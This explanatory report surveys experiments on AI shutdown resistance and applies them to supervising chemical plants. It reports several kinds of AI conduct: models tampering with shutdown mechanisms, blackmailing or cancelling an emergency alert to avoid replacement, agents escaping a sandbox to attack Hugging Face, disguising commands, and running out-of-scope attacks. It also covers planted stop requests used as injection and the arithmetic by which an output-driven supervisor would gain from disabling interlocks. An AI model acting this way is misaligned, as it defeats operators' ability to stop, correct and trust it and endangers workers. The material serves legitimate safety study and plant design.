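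Palisade had meanwhile run its own tests with clearer instructions. Resistance fell, but according to Futurism, Palisade concluded that removing the ambiguity "often does not eliminate it". The 2026 paper maintains this position, and its strongest evidence is the 97% figure. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's wording.

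An independent one-week project published by BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, compared Palisade's and Google DeepMind's wordings of the instructions in Palisade's environment. o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording, compared with 23% in Palisade's larger sample. It never resisted with Google DeepMind's wording. Both teams seem to be right about the instructions they tested, but they disagree about what it means that wording can make so much difference.

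In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, one critic argued that ambiguity was the wrong explanation for the model's avoidance of shutdown. In the critic's view, a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is doing what the theoretical argument predicts. If an explicit instruction stops the avoidance, that shows only that the model currently gives instructions more weight than that reasoning. One of the researchers accepted that the model was protecting its task, but distinguished this from a general preference for staying on that would carry over between tasks. He would worry much less about task protection, because a user who can set the goal can also set a limit on it.

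The experiments fit both views, since each predicts that today's models will obey a sufficiently clear instruction. The views differ on future models, and the critic expects more training on long tasks to make such instructions less effective. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that operators stopped 1,000 times a year would fail about three times, even if plant conditions matched the experiment.

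### A robot dog with a red button

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, published in February 2026, describes the test closest to physical equipment. A language model controlled a robot dog and had to patrol a room. It saw through the robot's camera and gave movement commands. The room contained a large red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". Pressing it would shut the robot down at its next action.

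In 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and then acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the software that would carry it out. Ten trials are too few to tell whether the real robot differed from the simulated one, since 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made the behaviour less common, but it still occurred in some simulated trials.

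The experiment shows that a model can connect something it sees in a room with its own shutdown and act on it, so the model meets the REPRESENTATION condition without anyone sending it a message. Palisade gave the model REACH, the ability to affect the stop, because the button was an input to a program that the model could change before the shutdown took effect. A hard-wired emergency stop cuts the power through its own circuit, so a model that tried the same thing would have had no program to change.

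### Stop requests during programming work

Schlatter and colleagues' experiments and the robot-dog trials each used one invented situation. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) instead took recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and observed what a model did next. They tested seven models, including some of the most capable in general use. Each model received six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

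The requests ranged from a plain "stop now, please" to a notice that the task had been cancelled or that production was down and needed the computing resources. The model could stop, postpone the stop, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm it came from a trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing software faults, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-chat, which consists of recorded sessions between real developers and an AI assistant, the rate was 1.4%. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. It failed to comply in only 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench, so its good result on one kind of work did not predict its behaviour on the other. OpenAI's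 GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

Compliance also depended on the kind of request. In the developers' sessions, Qwen did not comply with 18% of the plain requests to stop. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, did worst on requests involving a production incident, failing to comply with 7% of them. In every setting, agents complied most often when the task was cancelled, perhaps because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish.

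On the two benchmarks, most models that failed to comply proposed another task command instead of registering a refusal or a delay. A monitoring program that looked only for refusals would have missed most of these cases. In 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model had already checked the signature and received confirmation that the request was genuine.

These tests are further from a real stop than the earlier ones. No task commands ran in the benchmark tests, and the SWE-chat tests blocked them before they could run. "Carrying on" therefore means a model proposed more work in the first response or two after the request. That model might have stopped at the next step, and agreeing to stop did not shut down any running process. The models also had no shutdown mechanism to tamper with. Grok 4.6 complied in at least 99.6% of these tests, but this does not show that it would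 behave better than Grok 4 in Palisade's environment.

Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask for a stop would score as fully compliant. Plant managers would want to know about this kind of avoidance, especially if their agent can message staff.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Two other language models judged how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave the benchmark transcripts averages of 0.95 and 0.98. The developers' sessions averaged 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 for a reference set of transcripts from real use. The 1.4% on SWE-chat is therefore the most realistic of the three rates, although the judges' ratings do not measure what the tested models themselves noticed.

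### Unverified and planted requests

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the benchmark tests without a trusted operator or any way to check a request. For each model, they also planted 32 stop requests in files and query results that the model had to read for its task. The model should carry on despite these requests, because the text is only data. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

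| Model | Non-compliance, request verifiable | Non-compliance, no verification | Stops on planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

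Without verification, the models that stopped most readily for their operators also tended to be the easiest to stop with planted text. Qwen ignored every planted request and nearly half of the genuine ones. Gemini stopped for almost every request, genuine or planted. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model that both failed to comply with fewer than 10% of genuine requests and stopped for fewer than 20% of planted ones. All the planted requests were worded as an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer, which had been the most effective wording for genuine requests, so other wordings might have stopped fewer models.

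The signature check probably explains only part of the improvement in the second column. Kimi K3 received a confirmed signature in 27% of its Terminal-Bench tests. In the other tests, its non-compliance rate was about 5%, compared with 29% when there was no verification procedure. The procedure also gave models instructions, which stated that a trusted operator existed and listed the accepted ways to respond. Much of the improvement may come from those instructions, as it did when Google DeepMind told Gemini how to comply.

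In a plant, stopping on a planted request would be a spurious stop, meaning one that the state of the process did not call for and no operator had ordered. A spurious stop could also happen without an attacker. A supervisor agent that reads the shift log might find "cease all activity immediately", written for a maintenance crew, and disengage itself in the middle of a recovery. The plant would keep running, but with an unplanned handover. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) describes a related weakness in robots, whose obedience to safety instructions can put them out of service.

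Stopping devices have always had two faults: people may fail to use them in an emergency or may use them without cause. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of the red button beside an escalator, where a sudden halt can itself injure riders. A plant can avoid most of this trade-off by sending the operator's stop command through the control system instead of the text the agent reads. The agent then does not have to judge whether the command is genuine, and engineers can tell it to treat any stop request in a document as information about the plant rather than as a command.

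### Replacement and a cancelled alert

In the experiments described so far, the models had a task to finish. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* tested more directly whether a model would act to avoid being replaced. Each of 16 models played an agent that handled email for a fictional company. The agent learned from the emails that a new model would replace it that day, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In the main version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did.

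In a more extreme version, the agent managed emergency alerts while the executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. An automatic call for help had to pass through the agent, which could cancel it using a function that VentureBeat says was meant for drills. LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that the models cancelled the call about 60% of the time on average. The rate was 94% for DeepSeek-R1 and zero for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about the study, gives rates of 65% for Claude Opus 4 and 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.

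Anthropic called the alert scenario "extremely contrived", according to Fortune. The researchers deliberately closed off other options in their scenarios. In the blackmail version, for example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. Anthropic says models preferred ethical means when these were available. The rates therefore measure what models did when other options had been closed off, and don't estimate how often a working agent would face such a situation.

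The experiments tested two possible causes of harmful behaviour separately. In some runs the company's plans conflicted with a goal the model had been given, and in others the model faced replacement without that conflict. Either condition was enough to make some models behave harmfully, and no model did so when both were absent. The runs with only the threat of replacement are the best evidence in these experiments for something like self-protection, because the successor would have had the same priorities and done the same job better.

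Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later offered a less direct explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. They suggest that the model, faced with an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI characters in fiction tend to do. In one of their tests, on sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, a routine handover at the end of a shift would be much less likely to produce the behaviour than a dramatic scenario involving an affair and a deadline.

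Newer models do far better on the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone on the test. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, which can produce a perfect score. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Later models' scores are therefore better evidence of a general improvement, though these models may recognise the scenario, which has been public since 2025.

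The published improvements cover blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, but not the emergency-alert scenario. That scenario is the most like a plant because the agent could silence a warning meant for people. Follow-up work on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found other failures in simulated workplaces, such as agents that altered records or hid changes to code. An operator who relies on records to decide whether to take over would be more exposed to these failures than to blackmail.

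### Finishing, doubting and self-protection

The best-supported explanation for resistance is that shutdown would keep the agent from finishing its task. When Google DeepMind requested the shutdown after the work was done, all three of its models complied every time. In ShutdownMod, Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine but still postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". It also treated a budget warning that ended with an order to stop as a reason to hurry.

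Doubt about the request was the most common stated reason for non-compliance on Terminal-Bench. It accounted for 39% of non-compliant responses, and Qwen produced most of the responses that cited it. This doubt declined as the recordings went on, and Qwen's non-compliance fell from 22% near the start to 3% near the end. But on SWE-bench, non-compliance tended to rise towards the end, partly because more models said they had nearly finished.

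Self-protection is harder to detect. Biyani and colleagues used another language model to sort the stated reasons into categories. No category covered a wish to stay on, so that reason would have been classed as "other", a group that made up 8% to 17% of the non-compliant responses, depending on the setting. More than half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real one. Google DeepMind's test is more informative because it varied what would happen to the model and kept the rest of the instructions much the same. Telling the models that they would be wiped and replaced made no difference once the instructions gave shutdown priority. Anthropic found harmful behaviour when models faced replacement, but did not give them a comparable instruction to accept it. The evidence so far suggests that if current models prefer to stay on, clear instructions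 usually override that preference.

To stop an agent, an operator needs to know why it resists only if the stop depends on the agent's cooperation. An agent that resists in order to finish its task needs an instruction that stopping has priority, and perhaps assurance that someone else will complete the work. One that doubts the request needs a channel it can trust. Neither remedy would reliably help with an agent that was protecting itself. It might accept every stop that it expected to be temporary and resist only its replacement, or try beforehand to keep anyone from ordering one.

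If an AI plant supervisor resisted being stopped, the most important cause would probably be its tendency to keep working until its task is finished. The arithmetic task took minutes, but an agent told to produce 10,000 tonnes in 20 days has unfinished work almost whenever an operator might stop it.

### Limits on applying the results to a plant

The percentages cannot serve as estimates for a plant. In Palisade's two experiments, the model could change the mechanism meant to stop it. In ShutdownMod, stopping was a reply the model chose to give. A plant's engineers can put the stop in a layer the agent cannot write to, as in the Korean dry room, so the stop works even if the agent ignores every request to stop.

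The rates are more relevant to a plant that stops its agent by sending it a message. ShutdownMod's averages are one failure in about 125 requests on SWE-bench and one in 28 on Terminal-Bench. These are close to HSE's failure rates for operators responding to alarms, and plants back up those operators with automatic trips. Rates also vary widely between models. In a separate test of 19 models with the plain request and no verification, Claude Sonnet 5 failed to comply in 44% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in none. A supplier that changes the model in its product would therefore have to repeat the test.

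Delay can be the right response in a plant, although ShutdownMod counts it as a failure. Perez classes process plants as needing sequenced shutdown, in which the order of the steps matters. If an agent has raised a reactor's feed, for example, an operator may prefer to let it increase the cooling before it disengages. The European Union's AI Act requires that a high-risk system can be stopped "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely define a safe state. Engineers would have to define it for each operation to establish whether an agent that asks for two more minutes is following the procedure or should be cut off.

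The findings about motive matter most for an agent with broad access to computers. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking skills, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez cites an independent investigation which concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that was scoring them. The incident shows that agents working on an assigned task can get past controls outside an invented scenario, although it was not a shutdown experiment. Hugging Face ended the intrusion with its own defences, without the agents' cooperation and before it knew whose agents they were.

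## Interlocks and alarms when the objective is throughput

An AI supervisor can be indifferent to being stopped and still have a strong reason to interfere with a plant's protections. If its objective counts only tonnes produced, stopping the supervisor lowers its score only slightly, whereas a plant trip takes production to zero. Preventing trips therefore raises its score, by the same amount whether it does this through steadier control or by disabling the interlock that causes them.

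### What an interlock appears to cost

Suppose a unit earns $10,000 an hour and loses five days a year to needless trips, in which an interlock shuts it down because of a faulty sensor. Those 120 hours are worth $1.2 million. A supervisor that counts only output would value disabling the interlock at that amount.

The interlock also prevents accidents. Suppose disabling it adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident costing $2 billion in deaths, damage and compensation. The expected cost is $2 million a year, so disabling the interlock loses $800,000 a year on balance if the objective counts the whole cost. If the objective counts only lost production, and rebuilding the unit takes two years, the accident costs about $175 million, or an expected $175,000 a year.

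| What the objective counts | Gain from fewer trips | Expected accident cost | Net result of disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in normal operation | $1.2 million | $0 | +$1.2 million |
| Output, including production lost in an accident | $1.2 million | $0.175 million | +$1.025 million |
| The full cost of an accident | $1.2 million | $2 million | −$0.8 million |

Even the full objective gives the right answer only if the estimated risk is about right. The benefit of disabling the interlock equals the expected loss at a risk of 0.06% a year, or about one in 1,670. A supervisor that put the risk at one in 2,000 would calculate a net gain of $200,000 from disabling it.

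The plant's records can't show which estimate is correct. If the risk of an accident is one in a thousand a year, a plant has a 99% chance of running for ten years without one. A controller trained on records from those ten years would almost certainly find higher output and no accidents whenever someone had disabled the interlock. Plants are therefore better off making the interlock a fixed rule that no controller can weigh against production.

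Engineers can also reduce needless trips without weakening the protection. A common method is to install three sensors and trip the unit when at least two read too high. If each sensor has a 1% chance of reading falsely high at a given moment, and the faults are independent, the chance that two or more do so at once is about 0.03%. The same arithmetic applies to sensors that miss a real problem, so the method reduces both kinds of error. The two extra sensors and their upkeep probably cost far less than $1.2 million a year.

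Changing the objective is harder. Designers could credit the supervisor with normal output during a trip, so that it had no reason to disable the interlock. But then the threat of lost production would no longer give it a reason to avoid the conditions that make a trip necessary. Designers could give it another reason by penalising dangerous temperatures or pressures directly, as long as the readings came from sensors that the supervisor couldn't influence.

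### A restart under production pressure

People respond to the same incentive. On 28 August 2008 a vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. The explosion killed two workers and injured eight, according to the January 2011 final report of the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents (CSB, 2011). It followed a runaway reaction in a residue treater, a vessel containing the pesticide methomyl, during a long and troubled start-up.

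According to Safety and Health Magazine's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast*, investigators from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) concluded that Bayer, under pressure to resume production, too quickly restarted a unit that had been out of service for extended maintenance. The CSB found that staff had bypassed safety interlocks during the start-up, that nobody had reviewed and approved the operating procedures beforehand, and that operators lacked adequate training. The plant had also recently upgraded its distributed control system, and the control board was not properly configured for it.

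One of the bypassed interlocks should have kept workers from adding methomyl to the vessel under unsafe conditions. The operators, who were dealing with several equipment problems, had not filled the vessel with solvent first, so the methomyl was highly concentrated when it began to react. According to the Board's news release, quoted in the blog post *CSB report on Bayer CropScience* (2011), staff had also bypassed the interlock in earlier operations "with managers' knowledge".

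With so many failures at once, nobody can attribute the explosion to production pressure alone. The earlier bypasses presumably ended without an explosion, so the staff would have had reason to think the interlock was a nuisance. A language-model agent that learned the start-up from shift logs could find the bypass recorded as an ordinary step and repeat it, without calculating any gain in output. Someone who knows why the interlock exists would have to check such a procedure before an agent used it.

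The accident also suggests a safety reason to avoid needless trips. Each one leads to a restart, when the process is outside its normal range and operators have more to do by hand. A supervisor that prevents needless trips through better control makes the plant safer as well as more productive. Engineers should want this, but they should still deny the supervisor access to the bypass.

### Fewer alarms or less information

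Unlike an interlock, which stops production directly, an alarm alerts an operator, who may cut the feed or take over from the AI. An AI rewarded for output could therefore gain by keeping an alarm silent. This would also make a takeover less likely, even if the AI's objective gave no weight to staying on.

But there are good reasons to reduce the number of alarms at most plants. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026) describes a project at the Petromidia refinery, where operators routinely faced floods of alarms during disturbances. Some alarms switched on and off repeatedly, and others stayed on throughout normal operation. Engineers used Emerson's software to find the most troublesome alarms, and refinery staff checked proposed changes to alarm limits, priorities and suppression. Alarm rates fell to levels recommended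 by EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to alarm systems.

A 95% cut in alarms doesn't show whether engineers removed noise or hid information. Suppose a tank has a high-level alarm at 80%, and small waves on the surface set it off 60 times an hour. If engineers set the alarm to clear only when the level falls below 78%, most of the repeats disappear and the operator still gets the first warning at 80%. Raising the alarm to 90% would also stop the repeats, but if the level can rise by one percentage point a minute and the tank trips at 95%, the operator would have five minutes to respond instead of 15.

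Under alarm-management standards, the distinction depends on what the operator is supposed to do. The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, define an alarm as a signal of a fault or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. For each alarm, engineers record the likely cause, the consequence of ignoring the alarm, the correct response and the time available. They can remove a signal that needs no response. If a signal does need one, they have to justify and record any change that delays or silences it.

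The standards also distinguish between ways of silencing an alarm that a simple count would treat alike. An operator can "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a limited time, after which it returns automatically. Designers can program the system to suppress an alarm when it has no meaning, such as a low-flow alarm when the pump is meant to be off. Maintenance staff can take an alarm out of service under a separate authorisation. An agent that deleted alarms, or kept re-shelving the same one, would bypass these controls and still improve the monthly figure.

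Scoring an agent on the number of alarms therefore rewards it for removing useful warnings as well as unnecessary ones. The agent that cancelled an emergency alert in Anthropic's experiment would have been credited with one fewer alarm. A better test would replay the plant's past disturbances through the proposed settings and count how often the operator would still have received a warning in time to act. Engineers could then reward fewer alarms only where no useful warning was lost.

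### Language-model operators under pressure

Operators can come under pressure from production targets, and also from people trying to talk them into a mistake. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind of pressure in *NRT-Bench*, using five language-model agents in a simulated nuclear control room. One agent had final command, two ran the reactor and turbine sides, one handled minor field work, and one gave independent safety advice.

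An attacking program sent the team of agents a series of messages. Some claimed authority or urgency, while others built up gradually to a harmful request. An attack counted as successful if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core. The simulator checked this from the plant's state, so the result didn't depend on anyone's judgement of what the agents wrote.

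Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, with one model filling all five roles each time. The plant lost a safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of the sessions, depending on the model. The models were vulnerable to different attacks. Fifty of the attacks defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four.

In a separate experiment, the attacking program composed new messages for each of two models. The researchers compared defences, including ten optional checks on the agents' messages and actions. The table gives the share of sessions in which the plant lost a safety function.

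| Defences | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No optional checks, all conditions | 27.1% | 36.4% |
| All ten checks, all conditions | 20.2% | 38.5% |
| All ten checks, steady operation, no safety adviser | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| All ten checks, steady operation, with safety adviser | 1.4% | 43.1% |

With the safety adviser added, successful attacks almost disappeared on one model but increased on the other. This may be because Claude Haiku 4.5, when used as the adviser, approved many requests in the logs that GPT-5.4 mini rejected. The last two rows each rest on only 72 sessions per model and one random seed, so the exact sizes of these effects could change in a repeat. The results are still a good reason not to treat a second language model as an interlock, because its effect depends on which model the supplier installs.

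The simulation also had fixed rules that no agent could overrule. Nobody could bypass a safety system or suppress any of the 12 most serious alarms, such as the one for a reactor trip. Agents could suppress lesser alarms, but only with approval and while the reading behind the alarm was not in the emergency range. These rules were necessary, but if they worked as designed, every lost safety function came from actions they allowed or from actions the team failed to take.

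The percentages don't apply to a real reactor, since the plant was a simplified model described in text. The experiment also gave the agents no production target and didn't test whether they would accept being stopped. The results are still relevant to throughput because a manager's message demanding more output would resemble some of the attacks, and an agent that yields to a false claim of authority might also yield to a real manager in a hurry.

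### Agents that went beyond their instructions

No published test has given a language-model agent a production target and a way to disable an interlock. The closest evidence comes from computer security, where several agents in 2026 broke explicit limits while working on an assigned task.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how the July attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' interest in their automatic scorer. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and that these agents began looking for a way to deceive the scorer. The agents recognised that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task.

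The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions, and many therefore worked on ways to falsify it. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though every case it found was a small trial. A plant that scores its supervisor from an alarm log would create a similar incentive to alter the log, so the supervisor should not have permission to write to it.

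The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation that touched no live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the figures, which AISI published on 28 September. Astra completed an attack on software outside its task's scope in 29.2% of runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. Astra still completed some of these attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

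Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The same thing could happen at a plant if software answers an agent's request to bypass an interlock. A named person should approve each bypass, and the agent should be required to treat silence or a vague answer as a refusal.

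Neither case shows self-preservation. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were trying to pass a test, and some risked or ended their own runs to gather information for others. Several set up scripts to report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running, when the reports could not benefit them. Staying on is therefore unlikely to have been their main aim. They may still have had a weaker preference for it, since the incident was not an experiment to test how they responded to attempts to stop them.

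AISI's simulation measured whether a model exceeded its authority, and the published figures don't compare runs with and without a threat to shut down or replace the model. The institute's explanation of an earlier incident also suggests that the task was the cause. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. According to IT Brief UK, the institute attributed this to an agent's persistent pursuit of its assigned objective. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use their internet access.

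The tests were also deliberately permissive, because AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyber attacks. AISI warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. A plant manager therefore can't use the results to estimate how often an agent would interfere with an interlock. But given these results, it would be unwise to rely on an instruction such as "do not touch the safety system" when the agent has access to that system.

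### What independence prevents and leaves open

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, addresses access through equipment design. Like HSE, it calls for the safety system to be independent of the ordinary controls. If an AI supervisor replaces a reactor's temperature reading in the DCS with a false value of 180°C while the real temperature climbs past its 200°C limit, the safety system still closes the feed valve because it has its own sensor. This holds whatever the supervisor's motive and however skilled it is at persuading the operators.

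Independence doesn't stop a supervisor from running the process closer to its limits. In simple cases, the accident rate is

accident rate = demand rate × chance that the protection fails

where a demand is an occasion on which the safety system has to act. Suppose the system fails once in 100 demands. With one demand every ten years, the accident rate is one in 1,000 a year. If the supervisor raises the reactor's temperature to increase output, and demands become annual, the accident rate rises to one in 100. The safety system is exactly as reliable as before.

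A throughput objective could favour this change even though it causes more trips. In the unit that earns $10,000 an hour, 2% more output is worth about $1.75 million a year. If each trip costs a day's production, the extra 0.9 trips a year cost $216,000. At $2 billion per accident, the added accident risk has an expected cost of $18 million a year, but a supervisor that counts only output would ignore nearly all of it. Engineers can guard against this by fixing the range of permitted set points in the DCS and by investigating every demand on the safety system, including those it handled correctly.

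Maintenance creates another gap in protection, because technicians have to override a sensor or valve in the safety system to test or repair it while the plant runs. IEC 61511 permits the plant to keep running during an override only if an analysis shows that other measures reduce the risk enough. An AI supervisor with no connection to the safety system could still affect how long an override lasts if it schedules maintenance, drafts work orders or advises staff. For example, it might recommend postponing a repair until after a production run, which would leave the override in place for another week. This is harder if overrides expire automatically and only a person can renew them.

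A plant can also weaken the separation by letting engineers program the safety controller from a workstation that uses the same network and accounts as the DCS, even if the controller has its own sensors and logic. An agent that gained control of that workstation could change the trip limits without tampering with the sensors.

A test reported in December 2026 makes this more than a remote concern. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with a separate management section and a dedicated administrator workstation. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the research section in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models had instructions to break in, their safeguards were off, and no security staff were there to respond. A configuration error also gave them a better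 starting position than AISI intended. The network contained no plant equipment, so the result applies only to office computers and accounts of the kind that many engineering workstations also use.

Official guidance mostly limits where AI should have authority. The 2025 principles from CISA and its partner agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial plants. They also favour sending data out of the control network to the AI over giving the AI standing access. That suits an assistant that only advises operators. An AI supervisor that changes set points has to send values back into the network, so engineers would have to restrict which values it can send to a short list, as the Korean dry-room researchers did.

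After the December test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations of every kind to revisit their risk assessments. It also cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. For a plant, the obvious place to start is the list of accounts and computers that can change the safety controller's program. Many safety controllers have a physical key switch, which software can't turn, to block such changes while the plant is running.

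## A test for shutdown avoidance in a simulated plant

Restricting an AI controller's access limits its ability to prevent a shutdown, but doesn't show whether it would try to. Engineers could test this in a simulator, where nobody is harmed if operators take over late. There appears to be no published shutdown test of a process-plant controller, so the test below is a proposal. It draws on existing small artificial worlds with off-switches, detailed simulators of chemical plants, and experiments that change an agent's incentives one at a time.

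### Off-switches in artificial worlds

In the off-switch task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent moves around a small grid. It earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point at every step. On the way it has to cross a square where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place for the rest of the 100-step run. It can disable the interruption by stepping on a button, but this makes its path longer. The learning algorithm A2C learned to use the button, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not. Rainbow ignored the button only if, when an interruption replaced its move, its software made it learn from the move that actually happened instead of the one it had proposed.

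Langlois and Everitt explain that a programmer can treat an intervention either as a replacement for the agent's action or as part of how the world responds to that action. Q-learning ignores the intervention in the first case but learns to allow for it in the second. A plant test therefore has to record takeovers in the same way as the software that trains the real controller.

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, built a task that is closer to an operator takeover. A simulated person walks around the grid and sometimes presses a button that moves the agent by remote control away from the square where it earns reward. An agent trained without interruptions never disabled the button when interruptions began later, although its total reward fell from 9,967 points to 5,655. An agent that was interrupted during training went out of its way to disable the button, and earned 9,945.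 A plant controller that trained in a simulator without takeovers, and no longer learns, should behave like the first agent.

A test has to observe what an agent does, because the agent may not follow the incentives we calculate for it. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), agents on a grid could accept or deny a shutdown. One version offered so much reward for accepting that the best strategy was to keep stepping back onto the shutdown square until a signal came, but the trained agents walked on to the goal.

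### Adding a takeover to a plant simulator

Researchers have used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, to compare control methods since 1993. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (2023) tested an RL controller on a version with 41 measurements and 12 adjustable variables. Omata, Ootakara and colleagues describe a more realistic alternative in *Applications of Vinyl Acetate Monomer (VAM) Plant Model*, which runs on commercial software for training operators. This model covers start-up and shutdown as well as steady running, and it includes real operating limits, such as a maximum of 8% oxygen in the gas lines to avoid an explosion. Zhu and colleagues have already tested an algorithm related to the Yokkaichi one on a simulated plant of this type.

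Users of the vinyl acetate model can switch from its standard controllers to their own at any time. This provides most of what is needed to simulate an operator taking over from an AI, but someone would have to add a simulated operator for a controller to encounter a takeover during training. Ordinary digital twins may lack even this switch. In the test, the simulated operator disengages the AI at a chosen time, and PID loops control the plant for the rest of the run. The simulated interlocks and trips stay active throughout.

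The controller also needs a way to delay the takeover, or the test couldn't detect shutdown avoidance. Researchers can give it one extra output, a hold request, which postpones the next takeover by an hour. The controller can make one request per run, and the simulator logs it. A hold is harmless but briefly cuts production, so the controller has a reason not to request one. The rules allow holds. If they didn't, a language model might not request one simply because it was following the rules.

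A controller could also delay a takeover by disturbing the process instead of using the hold request. To test for this, a second version of the simulator should allow handovers only while a particular tank level is steady, as in the earlier tank example. Researchers can then count how many handovers an unsteady level delays.

### Matched pairs

A controller might use the hold for reasons unrelated to being stopped, such as finishing a delicate temperature change. To separate these reasons from shutdown avoidance, the test runs two versions of each controller that differ only in whether a takeover reduces their reward.

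*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) made a similar comparison with language-model agents in simulated office and computing tasks. The agents could take shortcuts, such as moving credits from another team's budget or changing the controls that would shut down a computer. Each task had eight versions. The rules permitted the shortcut in two of them, but it helped in only one of those two. Agents took it in about 8% of runs when it helped and 0.5% when it didn't. Since both versions permitted the shortcut, the difference suggests that usefulness influenced the choice.

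The table shows how to create the two versions for each type of plant controller.

| Controller | Takeover costs reward | Takeover is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| PID loop | No reward to change | No reward to change |
| Online RL | Reward ends at the takeover | Reward continues as if the controller had stayed on |
| Offline RL | Training treats a takeover in the records as the end of all reward | Training counts the value of continuing |
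| Language-model supervisor | Target counts only tonnes made while it is in charge | Target counts all tonnes, and fallback control makes as many |

It is hard to make a takeover neutral for an online RL controller. Riedl and Harrison point out that the controller has a reason to disable the button if the compensation is too small, and a reason to press it if the compensation is too large. They propose moving the interrupted agent into a virtual copy of its world, where it keeps acting and earning reward. This is easier in a plant simulator, because the software can copy the entire plant at the moment of takeover. PID loops then run the original while the AI continues in the copy.

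Returning the AI to the original plant could spoil the comparison. When Riedl and Harrison immediately returned an agent to its real position, it lost reward while it walked back. With a different layout and reward, an agent returned this way learned to disable the button every time. The plant test avoids this problem by ending each run before the AI returns.

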